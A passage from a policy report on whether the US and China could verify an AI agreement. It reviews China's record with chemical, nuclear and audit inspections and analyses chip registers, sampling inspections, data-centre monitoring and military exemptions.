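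The other 11 visits, less than a quarter of the total up to 2016, concerned chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China during the Second World War. Japan has to destroy them, and OPCW (2017) describes checking the work through on-site inspectors, documents and recording equipment. China has good reason to welcome these visits because they help ensure that Japan keeps its promise.

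China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the national office for the Chemical Weapons Convention. There are also provincial offices and, in some areas, county ones. The ministry regulates telecommunications too, so an AI treaty could draw on its telecoms officials, whose colleagues already receive foreign inspectors.

These inspections reveal little about sites that China has not declared. The US State Department has said it cannot certify that China meets all its obligations, because of Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. No member has asked for a challenge inspection to check.

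China has bad memories of the 1993 search of its cargo ship *Yinhe*, which the United States claimed was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied the claim but eventually agreed to a search in a Saudi port, with American experts advising. The search found none of the chemicals, and the United States did not apologise.

### Reactors and listening stations

As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China does not have to accept IAEA safeguards. Under an agreement in force since 1989, it gives the IAEA a list of civil plants, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The agency has chosen only a few, including a power reactor at Qinshan, a small experimental reactor near Beijing and a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi. China has more than fifty power reactors, but the agency has little reason to spend its budget inspecting a country that may legally have nuclear weapons.

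The Shaanxi plant is the most relevant of these to AI because China hosted inspectors there around secret equipment, although the secrets were largely Russian. Russia supplied the centrifuges in the 1990s and worked out with China and the IAEA how inspectors could check the plant without learning how the machines worked.

In 2002 China became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an Additional Protocol into force. Its version mainly covers nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons, so it is more useful to the IAEA for checking those countries than for checking China. China also used to send the IAEA a voluntary yearly figure for its civil plutonium, but it stopped after reporting its stock for the end of 2016.

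*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, nonetheless presents the country's civil nuclear sector as a useful precedent. Although its regulators lack real independence from the Communist Party, they are technically competent and work alongside the IAEA. This is a reasonable model for civilian data centres, but it provides no precedent for military ones.

China hosts a different kind of monitoring under the nuclear test-ban treaty. The treaty's worldwide network detects nuclear explosions using sensors for earthquakes, low-frequency sound and radioactive particles. The treaty assigns eleven stations and a laboratory to China. Chinese staff run the stations, which send their data to the treaty organisation in Vienna for all its members to use. These foreign-approved sensors on Chinese soil send data abroad, much as a monitoring device in a data centre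 would, but they mostly monitor other countries.

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but did not begin regularly sending data from its monitoring stations until 2013. The treaty's organisation certified the first Chinese station in December 2016 and had certified five by early 2018. China has never ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States.

### What China opposed in the test ban talks

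During the test ban negotiations in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, the United States wanted inspections to be easy to start and its own intelligence to count as grounds for them. Chinese diplomats replied that powerful states would use such inspections to harass weaker ones and spy on them. They objected to evidence from spies and wanted each inspection to require a two-thirds majority of the treaty's Executive Council.

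A draft required a simple majority of the 51 members, or 26 votes. After a late deal between Washington and Beijing, the final text requires 30. It allows evidence from a state's own satellites and sensors if the state collected it in line with international law. China made inspections harder to start, but accepted that it could not refuse one the Council had approved.

China's promise to accept inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is untested, because the treaty is not in force. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The head of the treaty organisation said that its network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear explosion. If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked for inspectors to search the Chinese test site.

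China has also accepted some military inspection under a 1997 agreement that limits its forces within 100 kilometres of its borders with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The five countries exchange figures and send inspectors to check them. Border forces are less secret than missile bases, and China was by then on friendly terms with these neighbours. Still, no Chinese law prevented the government from opening these units to foreign officers.

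### The laboratory exchanges

In the mid-1990s the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began a programme with their Chinese counterparts, including the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. They worked on unclassified problems, such as verifying a test ban and guarding and accounting for nuclear material. In 1998, at an institute near Beijing, they demonstrated a joint system for protecting nuclear material.

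The programme gave each side's scientists some idea of what the other's equipment could do and whom to call about it. It also let both governments discuss verification without first agreeing on a treaty.

In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American warheads and the neutron bomb. The report treated scientific visits as one route for Chinese espionage. Los Alamos had already dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist whom investigators suspected of passing secrets to China. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offences, but he pleaded guilty to only one, mishandling defence information. The judge apologised for his nine months in solitary confinement.

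The laboratory exchanges ended because of the suspicion of spying raised by the Cox Report, although no public evidence has traced a stolen design to the joint work on verification. The report's best-known case, the loss of data on the W-88 warhead, dated from before the exchanges began. Relations were also at a low point because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which Washington called a mistake.

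In this case, American fear of spying ended cooperation on verification. An AI programme would give at least as much reason for that fear, because a visiting engineer could learn more from a conversation about training methods than from one about locks and cameras on a plutonium store.

### Why China withheld audit files

The strongest evidence that secrecy laws don't rule out inspection comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors read the working papers, which record what the auditors checked and may include contracts, bank confirmations and interview notes.

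China refused American audit inspectors access. In 2009 its securities regulator, with the state secrecy and archives authorities, issued rules that required audit working papers to stay in China and any foreign on-site inspection to be led by Chinese regulators or rely on their results. In 2012 American regulators charged the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks with withholding papers on companies suspected of fraud. The firms answered that handing over the papers could break Chinese secrecy law.

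In 2020, after the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted inventing sales, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If China blocked inspections for three years in a row, the act would stop trading in the affected companies' shares in the United States. Congress later cut this to two years. In 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was blocking its inspections, which began the count for many Chinese companies, including some of the country's largest.

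On 26 August 2022 the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) signed an agreement with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and China's finance ministry on inspecting China-based audit firms. According to the PCAOB (2022), it alone would choose the firms, audits and suspected violations to examine. Its staff could see complete working papers, keep what they needed, and interview anyone involved in the audits. Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* calls the agreement the most detailed the board had reached with any foreign jurisdiction.

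The agreement did not allow anyone to withhold or black out material for any reason, according to the law firm Davis Polk. For restricted data, such as information that identifies individuals, inspectors would use a "view only" procedure, reading documents without taking copies. This ordinary form of managed access protects names and bank details well, but it would protect a training method much less, because an expert might remember the method after one reading.

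National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* points out that the two governments described the deal differently. The CSRC said that the Americans would obtain documents through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews. The PCAOB emphasised its freedom to choose what to inspect. These accounts are compatible, because the Americans could choose a file and the Chinese could deliver it. However, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*, the CSRC's wording suggested that China might resist audits of certain firms.

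### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong from September to November 2022. Holding the inspections there avoided mainland China's strict quarantine and gave Chinese regulators a chance to look through the mainland files before handing them over.

The inspectors chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. According to PCAOB (2022), they deliberately selected types of audit that China had previously refused to open, including audits of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. They began with five audits, then added one at each firm in which it had assisted another auditor. On the first day of fieldwork, one firm disclosed new information and the inspectors added an eighth audit.

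That last addition is good evidence that the board had a real choice, because Chinese officials could not have prepared for it weeks ahead. The board also asked for documents in two batches, halfway through the work and at the end, to test whether China would let them leave, and both arrived on time. The board had given the CSRC a list of witnesses four days before signing the agreement, and all the scheduled testimony was complete by 11 November.

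In December the board withdrew its finding that China was blocking access. Its first inspection reports, in May 2023, were harsh, although it had some reason to be lenient, since a ban on trading would also have hurt American shareholders. The Accountant, a trade magazine, reports serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In November 2023 the board fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

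Inspectors who find fault in seven files out of eight have probably seen real files, but this is weaker evidence that every file was genuine. If somebody had doctored one Chinese audit in ten, a random sample of eight would have had a 57% chance of including at least one, and the inspectors would still have had to notice it.

### How China changed its rules

The China Securities Regulatory Commission and other agencies revised their own 2009 confidentiality rules for overseas listings, so lawmakers did not have to rewrite the secrecy law. The agencies published a draft in April 2022 and the final version in February 2023. The new rules dropped the requirement that Chinese regulators lead the inspections and provided for cooperation between regulators instead. Working papers still have to stay in China unless the authorities approve their transfer.

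The revised rules also protect secrets at an earlier stage. A company must get approval before giving its auditor a document that contains state secrets, and must tell the auditor in writing about sensitive material it has provided. American inspectors can see the whole audit file, but Chinese officials can influence what goes into it. An AI inspector with access to complete training logs would face the same problem if the host had decided what the logs record.

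China could also protect its most sensitive companies by having them leave US exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec, China Life and two other state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which would put their future audits beyond the board's reach. They cited low trading volumes and administrative costs. A state could not withdraw a data centre from an AI treaty so easily, unless the treaty had a national security exclusion.

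### The audit agreement in 2026

The PCAOB reconsiders at least once a year whether a foreign government is blocking its work. Its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no finding of obstruction in force at the end of 2025.

The new American administration is more suspicious. Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, told senators in February 2026 that Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the board's new members, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In July the board punished a Hong Kong audit firm in its first new disciplinary order under its current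 leadership, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* (2026).

Inspections have continued and now also take place on the mainland. In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days there, watching inspectors work in Shanghai and meeting the head of the CSRC in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) adds that he was the first head of the board to visit the mainland since the agreement began, and that the American side insisted it would not lower its standards.

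The agreement has lasted four years, through a trade war and a change of American president. China gave way when its companies would otherwise have lost access to American investors, a penalty the United States could impose on its own. An AI treaty would need comparable pressure. Access to American chips might provide it for a while, but that access will be worth less to Beijing as Chinese chip factories improve.

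Audit files are also an easier case than AI. They describe commercial companies, most contain few state secrets, and an inspector who reads one cannot use it to build a rival company. The arrangement also never required American officials to let Chinese inspectors in.

### Would China sign and then cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants AI agreements because it intends to break them. They wrote their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long criticised arms control. They say American courts and agencies would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not have to. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in models and chips.

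Second, they argue that verification against such a government is "almost impossible", because the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein, with no change that an inspector could count. They say Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument. They would rather deny China chips, tools and expertise, and move as fast as possible.

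China's record gives some support to doubts that it would keep an agreement. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and a Chinese state company then sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges. In 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the deal.

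China's handling of the World Health Organization (WHO) after the COVID-19 outbreak is even more damaging, because it concerned access. An international team visited Wuhan in early 2021, but the Chinese authorities did not give the team the raw data it wanted on the first known patients. That July, China rejected a WHO plan for further work that included audits of Wuhan laboratories.

Most of these cases involved promises that nobody had a right to check. The WHO had no power to inspect, and the hacking agreement had no inspectors. Where China accepted detailed rules in advance, as with chemical plants and audit files, it has generally let inspectors in. This is evidence against the prediction that China would sign an agreement and then refuse inspections. It is weaker evidence that China would admit inspectors to a place where it was cheating, since governments tend to accept inspection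 where they have little to hide.

Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles. As they acknowledge, other governments knew about the violations and did nothing, so enforcement failed rather than verification. The audit agreement has stronger enforcement, because a formal finding of obstruction leads to a trading ban under American law.

Their point about counting is a strong objection to rules on how people use a model, but a weaker one to limits on very large training runs, because satellites can spot the data centres those runs need. They also list cases of chip smuggling and of Chinese organisations renting restricted chips through cloud services, to show how hard enforcement is. But those cases are just as much a problem for the export controls they recommend, which would also require knowing where the chips are and who is using them.

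### A joint proposal

Scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere have begun to work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on lessons from earlier US-Chinese cooperation. Its Chinese co-authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, both specialists in international relations. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises meetings of Chinese and Western AI experts, published the paper on 24 November.

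They first turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody could check, which partly answers the objection that nobody can inspect a general-purpose technology. They then discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The audit inspections are an example of oversight, since people with legal access examined records and questioned staff. A zero-knowledge proof about a training run would be proof-based, and monitoring chips or data-centre networks would be infrastructure-based.

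The mechanisms vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues call for more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry before anyone settles on an arrangement. They do not speak for either government, so their agreement suggests that the subject can be discussed in both China and the United States, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing or Washington would accept a particular inspection.

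In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) propose that American national laboratories, including Sandia, where they work, help run technical talks on AI with China. They also want the two countries to develop verification tools in ways that both can trust, which would revive part of what the weapons laboratories did in the 1990s. The laboratories know both the verification problem and what happened to the last programme, and would presumably want clear rules about what their scientists could discuss before any visits began.

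## Could states declare their AI chips and open data centres to inspection?

The audit agreement let American inspectors read Chinese files. To check a limit on AI hardware, inspectors would also have to look at machines, as they did under the missile treaties. Each side would declare its machines, and the other would visit to check the declaration.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has published a full draft of such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese firm DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Few governments want a limit that low, but the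 draft's articles on declarations and inspections could also work in a treaty with a higher limit.

### What each side would declare

Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, move it into a declared site and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own that many. The register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and how they are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any registered chips, and wait for a joint technical body to approve the move. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction, since an owner could repair a chip after reporting it as scrap.

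These rules resemble New START's, with chip serial numbers in place of missile production numbers. But New START allowed each side 800 launchers, while *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Diplomats could not track that many chips by exchanging notes, so the register would have to be a database.

The size of the smallest cluster on the list also determines how many sites inspectors have to consider. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for at least 7,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Most of these probably contain no AI chips, but someone would have to check. A treaty that limited only the largest training runs could ignore nearly all of them.

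Each entry on the list would help inspectors and also give something away:

| Entry | What it lets the other side check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Whether satellite images show a data centre there | A target, if the site is military |
| Chip types and numbers | Whether inspectors count the same number | How far the country's own chip industry has got |
| Serial numbers | Whether the same chip appears at two sites | Who sold the chips |
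| Power supply | Whether the declared chips account for the electricity used | How much room the site has to grow |
| Floor plan | Which racks to pick, and whether a room is missing | How to break in |

Declaring serial numbers would be particularly awkward for China. American officials could look up an Nvidia serial number in the company's records and work out which reseller had broken the export rules. If a Chinese factory numbers its chips in order, a rival can also estimate the factory's total output from a small sample, as Allied statisticians did with German tanks in the Second World War. Inspectors could avoid both problems by attaching their own numbered tags, but then nobody could match the chips to sales records, which are some of the best evidence that chips are missing from the declared list.

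The host could keep part of the list secret until inspectors needed it by handing over a hash of each rack's entry instead of the entry itself. Inspectors would then choose some racks, the host would reveal those entries, and inspectors would check them against the hashes to see whether anyone had changed them. The host would have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise an inspector could hash every likely entry until one matched.

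Under MIRI's draft, the joint body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China, which is a drawback for every other country. Russia would in effect be giving its chip list to Washington, and India would be giving its own to Beijing.

### A visit to a declared site

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology way to check a state's list of declared chips. Inspectors would visit declared data centres and confirm that a random sample of the listed chips was there. If they feared that chips would be removed between visits, they could install cameras and monitor the doors. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper says that states could do this almost immediately with current technology if they agreed to give inspectors physical access.

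*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out the steps in more detail. The paper is for American officials who want to know whether exported chips are still where the buyer says they are, but a treaty inspection could follow the same order. Before the visit, the host sends its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. On arrival, the inspectors check the identities of the staff against the list. They then compare the serial numbers in a random sample of racks with the inventory.

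A 2026 American case shows why checking identities matters. Prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

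A treaty would make this trick more tempting, because chips missing from a declared site could be running at a secret one. Inspectors should make sure the servers work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having a powered-on chip identify itself with the secret key stored inside it, which is much harder to fake than a sticker. But inspectors need the manufacturer's records to interpret the response, so Chinese inspectors in Virginia would have to trust Nvidia. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from the most capable states.

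Wasil and colleagues also want inspectors to look for signs of tampering and check that the site's combined speed is within the agreed limit. They expect a cheating host to hide hardware and falsify the logs, so inspectors need to look for unlisted chips as well as listed ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a version of the IAEA's design checks, which would help ensure that data centres have no hidden rooms.

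Inspectors can check the declared number of chips against the site's electricity use. A site with 50,000 H100s should draw about 70 megawatts at full load, including cooling. If the meter shows 100 megawatts, the inspectors should ask what is using the other 30, which could power more than 20,000 extra H100s.

After counting the chips in a rack, inspectors could put a numbered seal on it, then check the seal on the next visit instead of counting again. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites, according to Scher and colleagues. But a rack of chips is harder to keep sealed than a drum of plutonium, because failed chips have to be replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need 450 replacements a year, more than one a day. The host's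 technicians would need permission to break seals, provided that a camera recorded the repair and the host kept the failed chip for inspectors.

Cameras would monitor whether anyone adds, removes or swaps chips, so they could point at rack doors and loading bays and away from screens. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a host could use AI to generate a false live video of a data centre. They recommend cameras that hold a cryptographic certificate and are placed within view of one another, so that anyone tampering with one appears on another. After what happened to UNSCOM's camera relays in Iraq, a host might also insist on cameras with no transmitter. Inspectors would then have to collect the recordings in person, and might not learn for weeks that chips had been removed.

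### What the host could cover

Inspectors who are only counting chips do not need to know who uses them or what for. Without affecting the count, the host could switch off screens, cover customers' names on racks and cages, and clear papers from desks, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. It could leave one terminal on to report serial numbers.

Some operators treat their cooling designs as trade secrets, and the layout of a network may hint at how its owner trains models. The host could cover the pumps, pipes and cable trays and still let inspectors count servers and read their labels. But MIRI's draft also requires each state to declare how its chips are connected. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers can exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together, so a fast cable can turn two separate groups of chips into one cluster.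 The host could show inspectors where cables leave each hall, so that they can check the connections between halls, and keep the wiring inside covered.

The host could cover part of a rack, but it should not be able to withhold whole racks from the random selection. If it could withhold 50 racks out of 1,000 as secret, it could put every illegal chip in those 50, and the inspectors would find nothing however many of the others they opened. For a rack that was too sensitive to open, the host would have to offer another test, such as measuring the rack's power use.

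Cloud companies might worry even if the cover were perfect, because a new register every 90 days would show how quickly each of them was expanding and which chips it was buying. Confidentiality between governments would keep this information from the public, but companies might fear that a foreign government would pass it to their competitors.

### How many racks should inspectors open?

Suppose that a site has *N* racks, that *m* of them break the rules, and that inspectors open *n* racks chosen at random. The chance that they open at least one of the offending racks is:

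1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* racks from *N*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that include no rack that breaks the rules. If 20 racks out of 1,000 break the rules and inspectors open 100, their chance of finding at least one is about 0.88. A rough check gives nearly the same answer, since each of the 20 racks has a 90% chance of not being opened, which makes the chance of missing all 20 about 0.9²⁰, or 0.12.

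The chance falls quickly if the host cheats on a smaller scale. For a site of 1,000 racks:

| Racks breaking the rules | 50 racks opened | 100 racks opened | 200 racks opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The chance of finding an illegal rack depends much less on the size of the site than on the proportion of racks that break the rules. If 2% of a site's 10,000 racks were illegal, opening 100 at random would give inspectors about an 87% chance of finding at least one. But 2% of a larger site is a larger violation, so inspectors should open more racks at larger sites.

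Whether an 88% chance of catching the 20 racks is good enough depends on what they could do. If each held 32 H100s, their 640 chips, running at 40% of peak speed, would need about 45 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, and about 15 months to reach 10²⁵. Under the lower limit, even five racks would be a serious violation, because their 160 chips could reach it in six months, and a single visit would probably miss them. Under the higher limit, missing five racks would be acceptable. A second visit with a new random sample of 100 would raise the chance of catching the 20 racks to nearly 99%, as long as they were still there.

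The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they open the rack. If a convincing dummy fooled them half the time, the 88% would fall to about 64%. As with New START's spot checks, the host must not be able to guess which racks will be chosen or act on the choice, so the inspectors should choose once they are inside the building and all movement of equipment has stopped. They also need to be sure that the site has only 1,000 racks, since a rack in a hidden room cannot be selected.

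The calculation also applies only to the site the inspectors are visiting. They could open every rack at every declared data centre in the country and learn nothing about an undeclared warehouse.

### Chips that nobody declared

To find undeclared chips, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips. Better methods for splitting a training run across several small sites will also make each site harder to notice. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues also recommend a worldwide register and records of who has held each chip.

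In this approach, inspectors add up the chips that factories have made, subtract those that owners have destroyed or declared, and ask what happened to the rest. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and the remainder to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace many of these but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

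If 1% of the missing million chips were as fast as H100s and gathered in one place, they would form a cluster of 10,000 that could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Satellites would have a fair chance of spotting a site that size, but a much poorer chance of spotting ten sites with 1,000 chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other parts of verification do.

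Sales records could narrow the gap. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers or a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. According to Avellar and Grunewald, once a foreign company owns a chip, American officials may not be able to trace it without help from that company's government. Sellers can also forge documents, and Avellar and Grunewald expect paperwork checks alone to work only against people of low to moderate sophistication, which would exclude most intelligence services.

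MIRI's draft would have each government collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, and foreign inspectors check samples. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified project probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point. That argument is weaker for Chinese chips, because the Chinese government has authority over their sellers.

For those chips, inspectors would have to start at the factory. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a plant's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. MIRI's draft goes further: monitors would follow each new chip from fabrication to a declared site, and any plant where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. China, which has spent years trying to make its chip industry independent of foreign governments, would probably resist.

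Taiwan complicates this, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and Beijing does not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Keeping records from now on would not account for chips already sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Beijing would have to declare chips that it was never supposed to have, with serial numbers that might lead American investigators to the smugglers. Washington could promise not to use the declaration for prosecutions or new export controls. That promise would be hard to defend in Congress, but without it China would have a strong reason to leave the smuggled chips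 off the list.

Scher and colleagues also propose that governments offer to buy chips, subsidise electricity for owners who move them to monitored sites, and run undercover operations against illegal sellers. They want monitors at every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 within ten days and more than 100 within 100 days. The rest would take up to two years. This timetable looks very optimistic, especially in a country whose police do not want to find undeclared chips.

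Avellar and Grunewald propose a cheaper method that might suit a secretive host state, because no inspector enters a building. Officials would choose chip serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or similar office for checking. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

This test would be less useful between the United States and China, because a hidden data centre would probably be in the same country as the declared one. A Chinese operator could remove the chip from a secret cluster and deliver it as quickly as from the declared site. The test would show that the owner still had the chip, but not where it had been working. Armed forces would also be reluctant to put a chip back into service after a rival had handled it.

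Scher and colleagues argue that hidden chips would remain dangerous even after new chips outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, 1,000 hidden chips could do two years from now what would take 9,000 today.

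### Military and classified computing

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use large computers for tasks such as breaking codes and simulating nuclear weapons, and will want to keep foreigners away from these machines. MIRI's draft still covers the sites that house them, but would allow more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits. Scher and colleagues accept that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if members thought the rules unfair.

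A rough calculation shows what an exemption would cost. Suppose that a country has computing power equal to 2 million H100s and keeps part of it out of inspection. The largest training run it could hide depends on how many chips it excludes. At 40% of peak speed, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. This gives:

| Share excluded | Chips excluded | Largest hidden run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
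| 0.1% | 2,000 | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1% | 20,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 5% | 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 20% | 400,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The two sides cannot verify a limit lower than the figure in the last column. With 5% of chips excluded, neither could rule out a secret run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, or four times that over a year. To verify a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, they would have to keep the exclusion below about 3,200 chips, or 0.16% of the total.

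These figures assume that all the excluded chips could work on the same training run. That would be difficult if they were scattered across dozens of bases, though progress in distributed training is making it easier. An exclusion set as a percentage would cover more chips every time the country bought more, so negotiators should fix the number of excluded chips instead.

The simplest option is to exclude military computers entirely, on the model of American nuclear law. The host would not inspect them on other states' behalf or even say how many chips they contained. Each government could then exclude as much as it liked, for example by giving a commercial data centre a defence contract. Generals would find this option the easiest to accept, but it would make a cap on compute almost useless.

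A host could instead declare the total number of chips at its military sites and let nobody in. Inspectors could check this figure by subtraction. If production and import records showed that the country had 2 million chips, and inspectors could account for 1.9 million at open sites, no more than 100,000 could be at military ones. A 2% error in the records could leave another 40,000 chips uncounted, enough for a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rival would also learn how much computing power the armed forces had, and Congress would forbid that disclosure if it copied the nuclear statute.

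Separating military from commercial computing would help keep the exclusion small. The treaty could require classified work in commercial data centres to move to separate buildings, or to halls with their own door, power supply and network. The rest of each data centre would be open to inspectors. Separation would cost money, and armed forces that rent space from cloud companies would lose some flexibility.

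Inspectors could also count what entered the military halls, much as American inspectors watched what left the missile plant at Votkinsk. A new server contains no secrets, so they could check its chips at the loading bay. After the agreed number had gone in, the host could add another chip only by removing an old one. The host's own staff would have to handle the servers, to reassure the military that the inspectors had not planted anything. Old chips might still hold secrets, so the host could crush them in front of the inspectors. The weak point is the starting number, because the inspectors would not have seen the chips already inside.

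If one side suspected a particular base of hiding AI chips, it could ask for a challenge inspection in which inspectors stayed outside the fence, watched what left and measured the electricity going in. A base that draws no more than 5 megawatts cannot be running more than about 3,600 H100s. The measurement gives only an upper limit on the number of chips, since bases use power for other things. Newer chips would also do more with the same electricity, and power from a generator inside the fence would not show up in the measurement. A military that did not want to reveal its daily power use could insist on a meter that showed only whether the base had exceeded an agreed level.

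MIRI's draft would give the host 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and officials could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it. These terms are much faster and stricter than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose timetable would give a host days to remove chips.

Under the draft, an Executive Council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself, which no host can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft also limits each country to receiving 20 challenge inspections a year. Two rivals would do better to keep that quota and drop the vote, so that each could decide for itself where to send inspectors.

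Separate halls, a declared total and perimeter checks would cover some of one another's weaknesses. Inspectors could count new chips at the door, check the initial declared total against supply records, and inspect the perimeter of any base that still worried them. Both governments would have to accept a limit on their own military's computers and tell their rival what that limit was. The United States and Russia did this for deployed nuclear warheads under New START, but China has never given a foreign government such a figure for its own warheads.

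## Can a training run be checked without exposing the model?

A state could declare every chip it owns, train a forbidden model on 10,000 declared H100s and tell inspectors that the machines were answering customers' questions. Inspectors could detect the lie from a full record of the data passing through the machines, but that record would also reveal the model.

Most proposals try to avoid exposing the model by separating recording from checking. The host keeps the record of the training run and gives the inspector only hashes of it, which reveal almost nothing about its contents but would show any later change. Afterwards the inspector picks a few pieces of the record at random, and computers in a sealed room check them. If this works, the inspector learns whether those pieces passed and very little else.

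### Recording the traffic

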